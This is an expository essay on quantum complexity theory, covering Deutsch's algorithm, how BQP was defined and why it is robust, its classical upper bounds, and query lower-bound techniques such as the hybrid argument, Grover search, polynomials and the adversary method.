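# Quantum complexity theory as lasting research on machines that did not yet exist

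## Basic ideas and a short history

Quantum complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication is needed to solve a problem on a computer that works by the rules of quantum mechanics, and how that compares with the amount needed on an ordinary ("classical") computer. Its founding results date from 1985 to the mid-1990s, when nobody had a quantum computer of any size. Theorists proved much of the rest while the hardware was still too small to run anything of interest. People have since begun to build the machines, so researchers can check how a large body of theory about unbuilt devices has fared.

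### Qubits, amplitudes and one small circuit

A bit is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as the spin of an electron. It is described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. A group of m qubits has one amplitude for every string of m bits, or 2^m in all. Two qubits therefore have four amplitudes (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), and fifty have about 10^15. Amplitudes behave somewhat like probabilities, but they can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), and the squares of their sizes add up to 1.

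A quantum computer applies gates, elementary operations on one or two qubits that change the amplitudes while keeping the sum of their squared magnitudes at 1. A circuit is a sequence of gates. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. As Cleve explains in *An Introduction to Quantum Complexity Theory*, a measurement yields a single string of bits and destroys the original state. The probability of each string is the squared magnitude of its amplitude.

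The most important gate here is the Hadamard gate. It turns 0 into the pair of amplitudes (1/√2, 1/√2) and 1 into (1/√2, −1/√2). Measuring either result gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like tossing a fair coin. If the gate is applied twice to 0, however, the two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes ½ and −½. These cancel, so the qubit returns to 0 with certainty. Routes cannot cancel in two coin tosses, because probabilities are never negative. This cancelling and reinforcing of routes is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

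The smallest useful example comes from *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985). A black box computes a function f from one bit to one bit, and the problem is to determine whether f(0) and f(1) are the same. A classical algorithm must use the box twice, while the circuit given by Cleve, Ekert and colleagues in *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* uses it once.

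The box acts on two qubits, x and y. It leaves x alone and flips y if f(x) = 1, a form chosen because quantum gates must be reversible. The algorithm starts with x at 0 and y at 1 and applies a Hadamard gate to each, so the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11 become ½, −½, ½ and −½. The algorithm then uses the box once. Wherever f(x) = 1, the box swaps the amplitudes for y = 0 and y = 1, and because these are equal and opposite, the swap changes their signs. A last Hadamard gate on x then adds and subtracts the two halves of the list of amplitudes.

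| f(0), f(1) | Amplitudes of 00, 01, 10, 11 after the box | After the last Hadamard gate | Measured x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 1/√2, −1/√2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −½, ½, −½, ½ | −1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ | 0, 0, 1/√2, −1/√2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −½, ½, ½, −½ | 0, 0, −1/√2, 1/√2 | 1 |

So measuring x gives 0 exactly when the two values agree. The user learns nothing else, because the rows for (0, 0) and (1, 1) end up differing only in an overall sign, which no measurement can detect.

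Deutsch's own version was weaker. He started y at 0, and his procedure ended in "fail" half the time, so on average it saved nothing. He then proved that if a machine evaluates f on N inputs at once in this way, the chance of extracting a property that depends on all N values is at most 1/N, and he concluded that quantum parallelism could not improve average running times. The proof is correct for the states it covers, but it doesn't cover starting y in the state with opposite signs, where one use of the box always suffices. One of the field's founding papers thus drew too broad a conclusion from a correct proof, which is relevant to what it means for theory to last.

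### Measuring difficulty

Exact step counts mean little because they depend on which basic operations are allowed. Cleve points out that the parity of two bits takes five gates using AND, OR and NOT, but one gate if exclusive-or is allowed. Such choices do not affect the rate at which the number of steps grows with the input length n. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it, and theorists treat polynomial growth as "efficient". On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a method that needs n³ steps handles a 100-bit input in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2^n steps takes 13 days for 50 bits and about 40 trillion years for 100, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time. The obvious way to simulate a quantum computer on a classical one also takes exponentially many steps, because it stores all 2^m amplitudes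 for m qubits.

A complexity class collects the problems that some type of machine can solve within some budget. The classical ones that recur below, roughly as Watrous (2008), in *Quantum Computational Complexity*, defines most of them, are these:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.
- BPP is the same for a computer that may toss coins and may err with probability at most 1/3 (repetition and a majority vote make the error as small as one likes).
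- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time.
- The polynomial hierarchy, or PH, is a tower of classes built on NP, whose higher levels allow questions that alternate "there exists" and "for every", such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many solutions a formula has.
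- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

BQP, the quantum counterpart of BPP, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. In *PHYS771 Lecture 10*, Aaronson informally describes BPP as the problems efficiently solvable in the physical world if classical physics is true, and BQP as those efficiently solvable if quantum physics is true.

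A reduction converts every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that any method for the second also solves the first. Factoring reduces to order finding, which asks, given a and N, for the smallest positive r such that a^r leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For a = 2 and N = 15 the order is 4, since 2^4 = 16, and halving the exponent gives 2^2 − 1 = 3 and 2^2 + 1 = 5, the factors of 15. Some choices of a fail, in which case one tries another. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Circuit satisfiability, which asks whether some input makes a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output 1, is complete for NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete or found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

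### Oracles and queries

The computer scientist Ran Raz remarks in Communications of the ACM's *Quantum Leap* that "we almost never are able to actually separate these important classes," that is, to prove that they differ. BPP lies inside BQP and BQP lies inside PSPACE, so a proof that quantum computers beat classical ones would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which no one knows how to do.

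Theorists therefore often work on a different question that they can answer. They give both kinds of machine an oracle, a black box that an algorithm can query but not look inside, like the box in Deutsch's problem. Query complexity is the number of queries an algorithm needs, ignoring all other work. Cleve compares it to a game of twenty questions. Exact query counts are meaningful because they don't depend on which gates the machine has. Deutsch's problem, for example, takes two queries on a classical machine and one on a quantum machine.

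A quantum algorithm that makes few queries to a black box becomes an actual algorithm if an ordinary circuit that computes the same function can replace the box. Quantum factoring arose this way. A proof that many queries are necessary does not carry over to real computation, because an algorithm that can read the circuit may solve the problem faster.

In 1992, Deutsch and Richard Jozsa extended the one-bit problem to functions f of n bits, with the promise (a guarantee about the input) that f is either constant or "balanced", outputting 0 and 1 equally often. A quantum algorithm needs one query to tell which. A classical algorithm that must never err needs 2^(n−1) + 1 queries in the worst case, which for n = 50 is more than 500 trillion. This exponential gap disappears if the classical algorithm may occasionally err, because a balanced function gives the same answer on twenty random inputs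 with a probability of only about one in 500,000.

### From Feynman's lecture to error-corrected devices

The idea of a quantum computer began with a limitation of classical ones. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) wanted a computer whose size grows in proportion to the physical system it simulates. No method that stores the full quantum description can meet this requirement, because R particles that can each be at any of N points have N^R joint configurations, each with its own amplitude. Feynman proposed building the computer from quantum parts instead. He had not worked out which quantum systems could simulate all the others, though he believed the answer was simple. Deutsch (1985) described a universal machine. He also objected that Feynman's simulator needed new dynamical laws for each task, whereas a true computer has fixed laws and takes its program as part of its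 starting state.

In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined BQP and gave the first problem on which quantum machines need superpolynomially fewer queries than classical ones, even when the classical ones are allowed to err. That April the physicist Charles Bennett surveyed the new results in *Nature*, in a passage that the blog post *Prehistoric Quantum Algorithms* (2005) reproduces. He called fast factoring "an early but probably vain hope", arguing that if a machine tries some 10^50 divisors in parallel and one works, that single path hardly changes the interference pattern. In 1994 Daniel Simon gave a problem with an exponential gap in queries, and Peter Shor proved Bennett wrong about factoring with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that uses a hidden repeating pattern instead of trying divisors. Bennett was nearly right about blind search, where the best quantum method, which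 Lov Grover found in 1996, only reduces the number of steps to roughly the square root of the classical number.

These early researchers had no quantum computer to test their ideas on. The first devices with a few qubits appeared around 2000. In 2019, twenty-six years after BQP was defined, Google ran a sampling experiment on 53 qubits, and devices that correct some of their own errors as they run appeared between 2024 and 2026. Theoretical work continued throughout this period. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that, relative to an oracle, BQP is not contained in the polynomial hierarchy, and their proof used no experimental results.

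### Doing without the physics

Around 2000, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that researchers could study quantum computation without understanding the physics behind it. *One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing* treats BQP as "yet another complexity class", which anyone who knows the classical ones can study. Fortnow wrote that he drove a car without much idea of what a carburettor does, and studied classical computation without really understanding transistors.

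His argument for this is mathematical. He lists every configuration a machine could be in and forms a huge matrix T whose entries describe which configuration can follow which in one step. When T is raised to the power t, the entry that links the starting configuration to the accepting one is a sum over all computation paths of length t, with each path contributing the product of its steps. If the entries of T are 0 and 1, the sum counts accepting paths, which gives #P. If they are probabilities and each row adds up to 1, the sum is the probability of acceptance, which gives BPP. Allowing negative entries, requiring that T preserve the sum of squares, and squaring the final number gives BQP. On this view, a quantum computer explores many paths in exactly the sense that a coin-tossing computer does, but its paths can also cancel each other out.

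Fortnow held this view even though he thought it was still unclear whether the machines would be useful. In *Complexity limitations on quantum computation*, he and John Rogers had conjectured that BQP contains "no interesting complexity classes" beyond BPP, a claim too loosely worded to prove or refute. His approach does not depend on the machines being useful, because facts about matrices remain true even if nobody ever builds a quantum computer.

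Quantum complexity theory needs one premise from outside mathematics, which is that its matrices capture what quantum hardware can do. Fortnow asserts this in a sentence. Deutsch had made it central, arguing that people trust a pocket calculator because they believe the physical theory behind its design, and that which functions a machine can compute is ultimately an empirical question. The two positions are broadly compatible. Researchers rely on physics to choose the model and can then study it using mathematics alone, though no theorem about the model can show that they chose the right one.

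### Three senses of keeping value

Whether such a theory has lasted is therefore really three questions.

One question about an older result is whether it is still true. Proofs rarely turn out to be wrong, but claims based on them can, as Deutsch's remark about running times did. Comparisons with the "best known" classical method are the most likely to become outdated, since they describe what was known on a given date. For example, when Cleve wrote his introduction, no one knew a polynomial-time test for primes that did not use randomness. Three Indian computer scientists found one in 2002.

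Another question is whether the theory applies to the machines people have built, which are noisy and limited in size. Vazirani writes in Communications of the ACM that the early results describe very large quantum computers that behave like the ideal model, and that it is much less clear what smaller, imperfect ones can do.

The last test is whether anyone still uses the result, whether to design algorithms, choose cryptographic codes or prove further theorems. A result can pass the other two tests and fail this one. Shor observed that factoring matters mainly because public-key cryptography relies on its being hard. If everyone switched to codes that his algorithm can't break, it would still be correct and would still run on any large enough quantum computer, but it would have very little use.

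## How BQP was defined so that hardware details do not matter

When theorists defined BQP in 1993, nobody knew what a quantum computer would be made of, how accurate its gates would be or which operations would be easy to build. A definition tied to any of these details would have become useless once engineers chose a different design. BQP has applied to all the main designs since, because theorists proved that these details change running time by at most a polynomial factor.

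### From tape to circuits

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer since 1936, has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. In 1985, Deutsch kept this layout but built the processor and memory from two-state quantum systems and replaced the table of rules with one fixed unitary operation. A unitary operation is linear in the amplitudes and preserves the sum of their squared magnitudes, so it can always be undone. In each step, Deutsch's operation acts on the processor and a single memory bit, then moves the head one place. Looking at the machine mid-run would disturb it, so Deutsch reserved one processor bit as a flag that is set when the program finishes.

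The restriction to one memory bit per step is essential because quantum theory by itself requires only that an isolated system evolve unitarily. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that there is a unitary operation that flips a bit exactly when the program stored beside it would eventually halt. A computer with that operation as a basic gate could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Deutsch excluded such gates by requiring that each step involve only a finite part of the machine and follow a rule with a finite description.

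Deutsch's universal machine, which can imitate all the others, needs ordinary reversible computing plus eight operations on single bits. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps it imitates. This did not bother Deutsch, who was asking what could be computed at all. It did make the machine unusable as the basis for a theory of efficient computation, since "polynomial time" might then mean something different on each machine.

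In *Quantum Complexity Theory* (1997), the journal version of their 1993 conference paper, Bernstein and Vazirani constructed a universal machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Timing made this difficult, because two computation paths interfere only if they reach the same configuration at the same time. A loop that ends earlier on some inputs than on others ruins the interference. Bernstein and Vazirani proved that a machine can carry out any polynomial-time classical computation reversibly, in a time that depends only on the length of the input, provided the length of the output does too. They used these synchronized pieces to build loops, branches and finally the universal machine, which is classical except for one quantum operation, a rotation of a single bit.

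If any amplitude were allowed, someone could choose one whose nth digit records whether the nth program halts, which would give the machine answers that no program can compute. Bernstein and Vazirani therefore allow only amplitudes that a classical computer can calculate to n bits in time polynomial in n. Other researchers soon showed that the amplitudes 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and 1 are enough to define BQP.

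Quantum Turing machines are awkward to program, and most researchers now use circuits. Yao (1993), in *Quantum Circuit Complexity*, proved that a polynomial-size circuit can reproduce any polynomial-time run of a quantum Turing machine. In t steps the head moves at most t cells from its start, so only 2t + 1 cells matter. Yao gives each cell a bundle of wires that hold its symbol, the processor's state if the head is there, and a marker for whether the head is absent, waiting to act or finished acting. One gate covers three neighbouring cells and performs a step of the machine if the head is waiting on the middle one. A row of these gates, each shifted along by one cell, performs the step wherever the head is. A sequence of t rows performs the whole run, using a number of gates proportional to t².

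The obvious rule for this gate, to do nothing unless the head is waiting, isn't unitary, because it can send two different inputs to the same output. Yao noticed that many combinations of markers never occur in a run, so the gate can be made unitary by choosing freely what it does to them.

In the other direction, a quantum Turing machine can follow a circuit diagram gate by gate, but it must first obtain the diagram. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so an algorithm is a family of circuits, and without some restriction a designer could build the answers to an uncomputable problem into the family. Nishimura and Ozawa, in *Computational Complexity of Uniform Quantum Circuit Families and Quantum Turing Machines*, observe that Yao never stated the restriction. They required that an ordinary computer be able to work out the circuits efficiently, and proved that circuit families and quantum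 Turing machines then solve the same problems in polynomial time with bounded error.

The definition that Watrous gives is the usual modern one. A yes-or-no problem is in BQP if an ordinary computer, given n, can write out in polynomial time a circuit Q_n, built from a fixed finite set of gates, with two properties:

- for every input x of length n whose answer is "yes", Q_n accepts x with probability at least 2/3;
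- for every input x of length n whose answer is "no", Q_n accepts x with probability at most 1/3.

If the problem comes with a promise, the circuit may do anything on inputs that break it.

### Error, precision and gate sets

The number 1/3 in the definition is arbitrary. Running the circuit k times and taking a majority vote brings the chance of a wrong answer below e^(−k/18), so 250 runs make it less than one in a million and 500 runs less than one in a trillion. More generally, Watrous states that any two acceptance probabilities for "yes" and "no" will work if they differ by at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n. If they differ by δ, telling them apart takes roughly 1/δ² runs. A gap that shrinks as 2^−n would therefore take exponentially many runs, and the rule excludes it.

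Imprecise gates are a more serious worry, because amplitudes are continuous. Bernstein and Vazirani showed that even a long computation doesn't need them to extreme precision. If it did, a quantum computer would be an analog device that no one could build to specification. Suppose one step is slightly wrong, so that the list of amplitudes differs from the correct one by a small error vector. Later steps are unitary, so they can rotate this vector but not lengthen it. The errors therefore at worst add up, and if each step is off by at most δ, the total error after T steps is at most Tδ.

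If a computation runs for T = 1,000,000 steps and the total error allowed is 1/100, each step may be off by 10^−8, which takes 27 bits to specify. The full theorem also accounts for the number of symbols and internal states of the machine. With three symbols and ten states, Bernstein and Vazirani's formula gives 37 bits per amplitude to keep the probabilities of all outcomes within 1/100. Making the run a million times longer adds only 20 bits, since the requirement grows as log T.

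An early version of Bernstein and Vazirani's paper had a much weaker bound, in which the number of bits of precision grew as a power of T. The computer scientist Richard Lipton objected that k bits means setting a physical quantity, such as the angle of a polarizer, to one part in 2^k. A million bits would mean one part in a number with about 300,000 digits. Bernstein and Vazirani proved the logarithmic bound shortly afterwards. Gates on existing hardware are far less precise than even one part in 10^8, so long computations also depend on error correction.

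Different hardware also offers different gates, but Robert Solovay and Alexei Kitaev independently proved in the 1990s that the choice hardly matters. If a finite set of gates includes the inverse of each gate, and products of those gates come arbitrarily close to every operation on some fixed number of qubits, then the number of gates needed to get within ε of any one of those operations grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

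The proof improves a rough approximation in rounds. If the available sequences can approximate any operation to within ε, the remaining correction is close to doing nothing. It can be written as "do V, do W, undo V, undo W", where V and W are each about √ε away from doing nothing. Replacing V and W with available sequences accurate to ε leaves an error of about ε^(3/2), because most of the error cancels between the doing and the undoing. The new sequence is five times as long, because it contains the first approximation, V, W and their two inverses. Each round therefore multiplies the length by 5 and the number of correct digits by 1.5, so the length grows roughly as the fourth power of log(1/ε).

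BQP would be the same class without this theorem. Repeating one rotation by a suitable irrational fraction of a circle comes within ε of any angle after about 1/ε repetitions, which is still polynomial in T when ε = 1/(100T). But more efficient methods need far fewer gates, which matters in practice. For the gate set that most error-corrected designs use, Neil Ross and Peter Selinger found a method in 2014 that typically needs about 3 log₂(1/ε) of the most resource-intensive gates for a one-qubit rotation.

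| Steps T | Error allowed per step | Bits to specify it | Repetitions of one fixed rotation | Expensive gates by Ross and Selinger's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−5 | 17 | about 100,000 | about 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−8 | 27 | about 100 million | about 80 |
| 10^12 | 10^−14 | 47 | about 10^14 | about 140 |

Much of BQP's stability comes from the error its definition allows. The choice of gates matters for algorithms that must never err, because one finite gate set generally cannot reproduce another's amplitudes exactly, however long the sequence. Nishimura and Ozawa left open whether quantum circuits and quantum Turing machines are equivalent for zero-error algorithms, and suspected that they might not be. In 2009 they proved that the two are exactly equivalent when the circuits use finite gate sets.

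Programmers also expect to use one program inside another. A quantum program may leave scratch work behind, and this can spoil interference. In Deutsch's one-bit problem, if the box kept a record of which x it had been given, the two halves of the computation would no longer cancel, and the final measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. The remedy is to run the subroutine, copy its answer, and run it backwards to erase everything else. The subroutine's error must first be reduced by repetition so that the copying hardly disturbs the state. Watrous presents the resulting theorem, by Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani, as BQP^BQP = BQP, which means that a quantum computer that can call an oracle for any BQP problem still solves only BQP problems.

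### Machines that are not built from gates

Physicists have since proposed quantum computers that don't apply a sequence of gates. In 2000 Edward Farhi and colleagues described one such machine, the adiabatic computer. It starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple physical system, and the operator slowly changes the forces until the lowest-energy state of the new system encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough, the computer stays in the lowest-energy state throughout. A circuit can imitate this by cutting the change into short intervals and approximating each with a few gates.

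The converse is harder to prove. Dorit Aharonov and five colleagues did so in 2004 by turning any circuit of T gates into an energy function whose lowest-energy state contains the circuit's state after every step, each paired with a clock reading. They showed that the gap between the two lowest energies shrinks only polynomially with T. That gap determines how slowly the energy function must change, so polynomial time is enough.

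Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel proposed a different scheme in 2001. Their machine first prepares a large grid of entangled qubits, whose joint state cannot be split into separate amplitudes for each qubit. The grid is the same for every problem of a given size. The machine then computes by measuring the qubits one by one, using earlier results to choose the setting of each measurement. Each measurement destroys the state of one qubit but passes the computation on to its neighbours with a gate applied. It can also introduce a random but known flip, which later settings correct. Each gate of an ordinary circuit uses up a fixed number of grid qubits, and an ordinary circuit can prepare and measure the grid, so the two models have equal power.

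Topological computers would store information in anyons, particle-like disturbances in certain thin materials. Moving anyons around one another applies a gate that depends on the order in which they cross, not their exact route, which should protect the gate from small errors. In 2002 Michael Freedman, Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang showed that circuits can simulate such systems efficiently. The same year Freedman, Michael Larsen and Wang showed that some kinds of anyon can approximate every gate. These proofs came roughly a decade after BQP was defined and required no change to the definition.

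### An upper limit on BQP

Bernstein and Vazirani proved that BQP lies inside PSPACE, an upper bound that applies to all of these machines. Storing every amplitude would take too much memory, about 18 million gigabytes for 50 qubits, so their simulation calculates amplitudes as they are needed, using the sum over computation paths that Fortnow described. For each accepting outcome, it follows one path at a time, multiplies the amplitudes of the path's steps, adds the product to a running total and erases its work before starting the next path. It then squares the magnitude of the total and adds the result to the probability of acceptance.

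At any moment the algorithm holds one path and a few running totals, all of polynomial size. Rounding is harmless because, with a number of bits proportional to log T, it lowers a success probability of 2/3 to no less than 7/12. The algorithm is slow, though, because each Hadamard gate doubles the number of paths, so a circuit with 100 Hadamard gates can have 2^100 paths.

A tighter bound uses PP, a class like BPP but without any margin: a coin-tossing machine must accept with probability above 1/2 when the answer is "yes" and at most 1/2 when it is "no", and the difference may be exponentially small. Watrous gives a proof that turns the positive and negative contributions of a quantum computation into accepting and rejecting runs of a classical machine. The quantum machine's acceptance probability then equals the number of accepting runs minus the number of rejecting ones, divided by a known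 power of two, and a PP machine can test whether it exceeds 1/2. The known inclusions are therefore

P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE.

If P were equal to PP, BPP and BQP would also equal P. A proof that BQP is larger than BPP would therefore show that P differs from PP, and so also from PSPACE. Bernstein and Vazirani concluded that no such proof was possible without "a major breakthrough in complexity theory", and they offered an oracle problem as evidence instead.

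### Changes that do alter the class

Watrous shows that BQP becomes PP if its definition drops the margin of error and requires only that acceptance probabilities be above or below 1/2. Other changes alter the physics, and they show which features of quantum mechanics keep BQP as small as it is.

In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd considered what would happen if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear, as the physicist Steven Weinberg had suggested it might be, though experiments have found no sign of this. A quantum computer can test all 2^n candidate solutions of an NP-complete problem at once and record the results in one extra qubit. But if only one candidate works, that qubit's state differs by only an exponentially small amount from its state when none do. Unitary operations preserve the distance between two states, which is also why they don't amplify errors. A nonlinear operation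 could double the distance at each step, making the difference detectable after a number of steps proportional to n. Abrams and Lloyd showed that such a machine could solve NP-complete and even #P problems in polynomial time. In general, it could also amplify errors this way, and an error of 10^−8 would become overwhelming after about 27 doublings.

Postselection is the imaginary power to keep only the runs in which a measurement gives a chosen result, however rare, without counting the discarded runs toward the running time. With it, a computer could test 2^100 candidates at once, keep only the runs that found a solution and read the solution off. A real machine would need about 2^100 runs. Aaronson proved in 2005 that quantum computers with postselection solve exactly the problems in PP. One half of the proof again uses sums over paths. The probability of acceptance among the surviving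 runs is a ratio of two such sums, and a PP machine can compare them. Theorists now use postselection mainly to prove that sampling is hard.

A time machine would make computers even more powerful. In 1991 Deutsch proposed that a system sent back in time must be consistent, meaning that the state that enters the loop equals the state that comes out. Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that under this rule both classical and quantum computers could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The program makes the loop carry out one step of a long computation, arranged so that the only consistent states contain the final answer. The laws of physics would then have to produce such a state, so the computer would not have to find it.

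Some gate sets are too weak to reach BQP. Watrous builds circuits mainly from three gates: the Hadamard gate, a phase gate that multiplies the amplitude of 1 by i, and the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1. Daniel Gottesman and Emanuel Knill proved in the late 1990s that an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit in polynomial time if the Toffoli gate is replaced by a controlled-NOT gate, which flips a second bit if the first is 1. These circuits can still entangle any number m of qubits and put them in a superposition of all 2^m bit strings, but a table of roughly 2m² bits describes the state completely. Entanglement and interference are therefore not enough for a quantum speedup.

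Other devices, such as networks of non-interacting photons, probably have computational power between BPP and BQP. Most of the annealing machines D-Wave has sold implement a narrower family of energy functions than the proof by Aharonov and her colleagues uses, so the proof does not show that these machines can run every quantum algorithm.

### Physical assumptions that remain

The definition still depends on several claims about nature. One is that quantum mechanics stays exactly linear for systems of thousands or millions of qubits. Another is that builders can keep adding qubits without the cost or error rate of each gate growing too fast.

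The definition also assumes that there is no noise, a limitation Deutsch acknowledged from the start. He wrote that his machines were "still unphysical in one important respect", because their evolution was strictly unitary. By the third law of thermodynamics, no finite process can completely isolate a system from its surroundings. The bound on precision does not solve this problem. It helps only when the error per step is below about 1/T, but a steady leak to the environment adds the same error at every step, however long the computation.

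BQP might also be too small if nature allows an efficient process that circuits cannot imitate. Bernstein and Vazirani left open whether a quantum cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all act at once, is more powerful than their machine. Pablo Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner later proved that any unitary evolution of such a grid breaks down into local gates, as long as influences spread at a limited speed. In 2012 Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill gave a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for particle collisions in a simple quantum field theory. No one has a comparable result for quantum gravity, partly because physicists have not settled on a theory of it.

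## Proofs of what quantum computers cannot do quickly

Most of the limits that theorists can prove for quantum computers concern how many times the computer must query a black box. The three main methods for proving them date from 1994, 1998 and 2000. The results rest only on the rules for how amplitudes change, not on any unproved conjecture.

### The hybrid argument

The standard test case is an unordered list of N items, one of which is marked. A query names an item and returns 1 if it is marked and 0 if it is not. A classical search needs about N/2 queries on average. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that a quantum computer needs a number proportional to √N, even though it can ask about all N items in a single query.

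Their proof, called the hybrid argument, compares two runs of the same T-query algorithm. In one run the box is empty and always answers 0. In the other, only item y is marked. The version that Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, uses has four steps:

1. At each query, the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes add up to 1. Call the share that belongs to queries about y the weight on y. Over T queries, the weights on all N items add up to at most T.
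2. Swapping the empty box for the other one at a single query affects only the amplitudes that ask about y. If the weight on y is w, the list of amplitudes moves by a distance of at most 2√w.
3. Now swap the boxes one query at a time, which gives a chain of hybrid runs between the two originals. Later steps cannot lengthen a difference, for the same reason that they cannot amplify gate errors. The two final states are therefore at most 2(√w₁ + … + √w_T) apart.
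4. The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so the squared distance is at most 4T times the total weight on y. Adding this up over all N choices of y gives at most 4T².

The average squared distance is therefore at most 4T²/N. If an algorithm finds the marked item reliably, its final states must differ from the empty-box state by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows, so T must grow at least as fast as √N. For a million items and 100 queries, the average squared distance is at most 0.04, so the computer usually ends in almost the same state as if nothing were marked. Zalka's figures imply that finding the item with certainty takes at least about √(N/2) queries, or 707 for a million items.

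The proof also shows why there is a speedup. Each classical query adds 1/N to the chance of success, while each quantum query can add about 2/√N to the distance between the two states, and the chance of success grows as the square of that distance. After 100 queries in a search of a million items, the chance of success is about 4% for the best quantum method and 0.01% for a classical one.

### Grover's algorithm

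Grover's *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996) gave a method that meets the bound. The method starts with equal amplitudes for all N items and then repeats two operations. The first uses a query to flip the sign of the marked item's amplitude. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude that was d below the average ends up d above it.

When Grover's algorithm searches four items, each item's amplitude starts at ½. The query changes the marked item's amplitude to −½, which makes the average ¼. Reflecting every amplitude about that average turns −½ into 1 and each ½ into 0, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty after one query.

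For larger N, each round rotates the state by an angle of about 2/√N towards the marked item. It takes about (π/4)√N rounds to get there, or 785 for a million items. If the rounds continue, the state rotates past the marked item, and after about 1,570 rounds the chance of finding it is almost zero.

Theorists appear to have proved a limit on the speed of quantum search before anyone had found a fast quantum search algorithm. Aaronson (2021), in *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity*, dates the bound to 1994, two years before Grover's discovery, and Høyer and Špalek (2005), in *Lower Bounds on Quantum Query Complexity*, give the same year. The surviving documents alone don't settle which came first. The paper by Bennett and colleagues is dated 12 December 1996, already discusses Grover's algorithm, and appeared in a journal in 1997. Grover's updated paper cites the bound and thanks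 Bernstein for supplying the argument.

Zalka closed the gap between 707 and 785. Step 3 of the hybrid argument allows all T changes to point in the same direction, but in Grover's algorithm they bend along an arc. After correcting for this, Zalka showed that for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of success than Grover's.

### The polynomial method

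*Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, 1998) introduced a different way to prove such bounds. Let the box hold N bits x₁, …, x_N. Before the first query, the amplitudes don't depend on these bits. A query about bit i swaps two amplitudes α and β if x_i = 1 and leaves them alone if x_i = 0, so α becomes (1 − x_i)α + x_iβ. Each query therefore raises the degree of the amplitudes, as polynomials in the input bits, by at most 1. The gates between queries don't raise the degree, because they only add up multiples of amplitudes. After T queries every amplitude has degree at most T, so the probability of acceptance, a sum of squared magnitudes, has degree at most 2T.

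If the answer depends only on how many of the input bits are 1, averaging over all orderings of the input gives a polynomial q(k) in one variable, the number k of ones. Its degree is still at most 2T. It remains to find the minimum degree of a polynomial that takes the required values.

The parity problem is to decide whether k is odd. For an algorithm with error at most 1/3, q(k) must be at most 1/3 for even k and at least 2/3 for odd k. So q crosses ½ at least N times between 0 and N, which requires degree at least N, and T is therefore at least N/2. N/2 queries are also enough. Deutsch's one-bit problem amounts to finding the parity of two bits with one query, so an algorithm can split the input into N/2 pairs and use one query on each.

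OR asks whether any bit is 1, which is the decision version of search. Here q(0) is at most 1/3 and q(1) is at least 2/3, so the slope of q is at least 1/3 somewhere between 0 and 1. Because q is a probability at every whole number from 0 to N, it stays between 0 and 1 at those points. A low-degree polynomial cannot rise that steeply at one end of a long range and stay within those bounds along the rest. By a theorem from the 1960s, if a polynomial stays within a band of height h at the whole numbers from 0 to N and has slope at least c somewhere in that range, its degree is at least √(cN/(c + h)). With c = 1/3 and h = 1, this is √N/2, so T is at least √N/4.

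| Function of N bits | Quantum queries, error up to 1/3 | Quantum queries, no error |
|---|---|---|
| OR | proportional to √N | N |
| Parity | N/2 | N/2 |
| Majority | proportional to N | proportional to N |

The N in the top row means that quantum search has no advantage over classical search if it must never err. Grover's method is certain to succeed with four items only because exactly one is promised to be marked. Parity is close to the hardest any function can be, because Wim van Dam showed that about N/2 + √N queries are enough to learn the whole input with good probability.

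### The adversary method

In *Quantum lower bounds by quantum arguments* (2000), Ambainis put the input into a superposition. The algorithm and the box start out unentangled. If the algorithm gives the right answer for every input, its answer must end up entangled with the contents of the box, but each query can create only limited entanglement.

To measure this, Ambainis uses a matrix with a row and a column for each possible input, which describes the state of the box alone. In the search problem there are N inputs, one for each position of the marked item, and every entry starts at 1/N. An algorithm with error probability ε must shrink each off-diagonal entry to at most 2√(ε(1 − ε)) times its initial size. For an error probability of 1%, the sum of these entries must fall from N − 1 to about a fifth of that. One query can lower the sum by at most 2√(N − 1), so the algorithm needs at least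 about 0.4√N queries.

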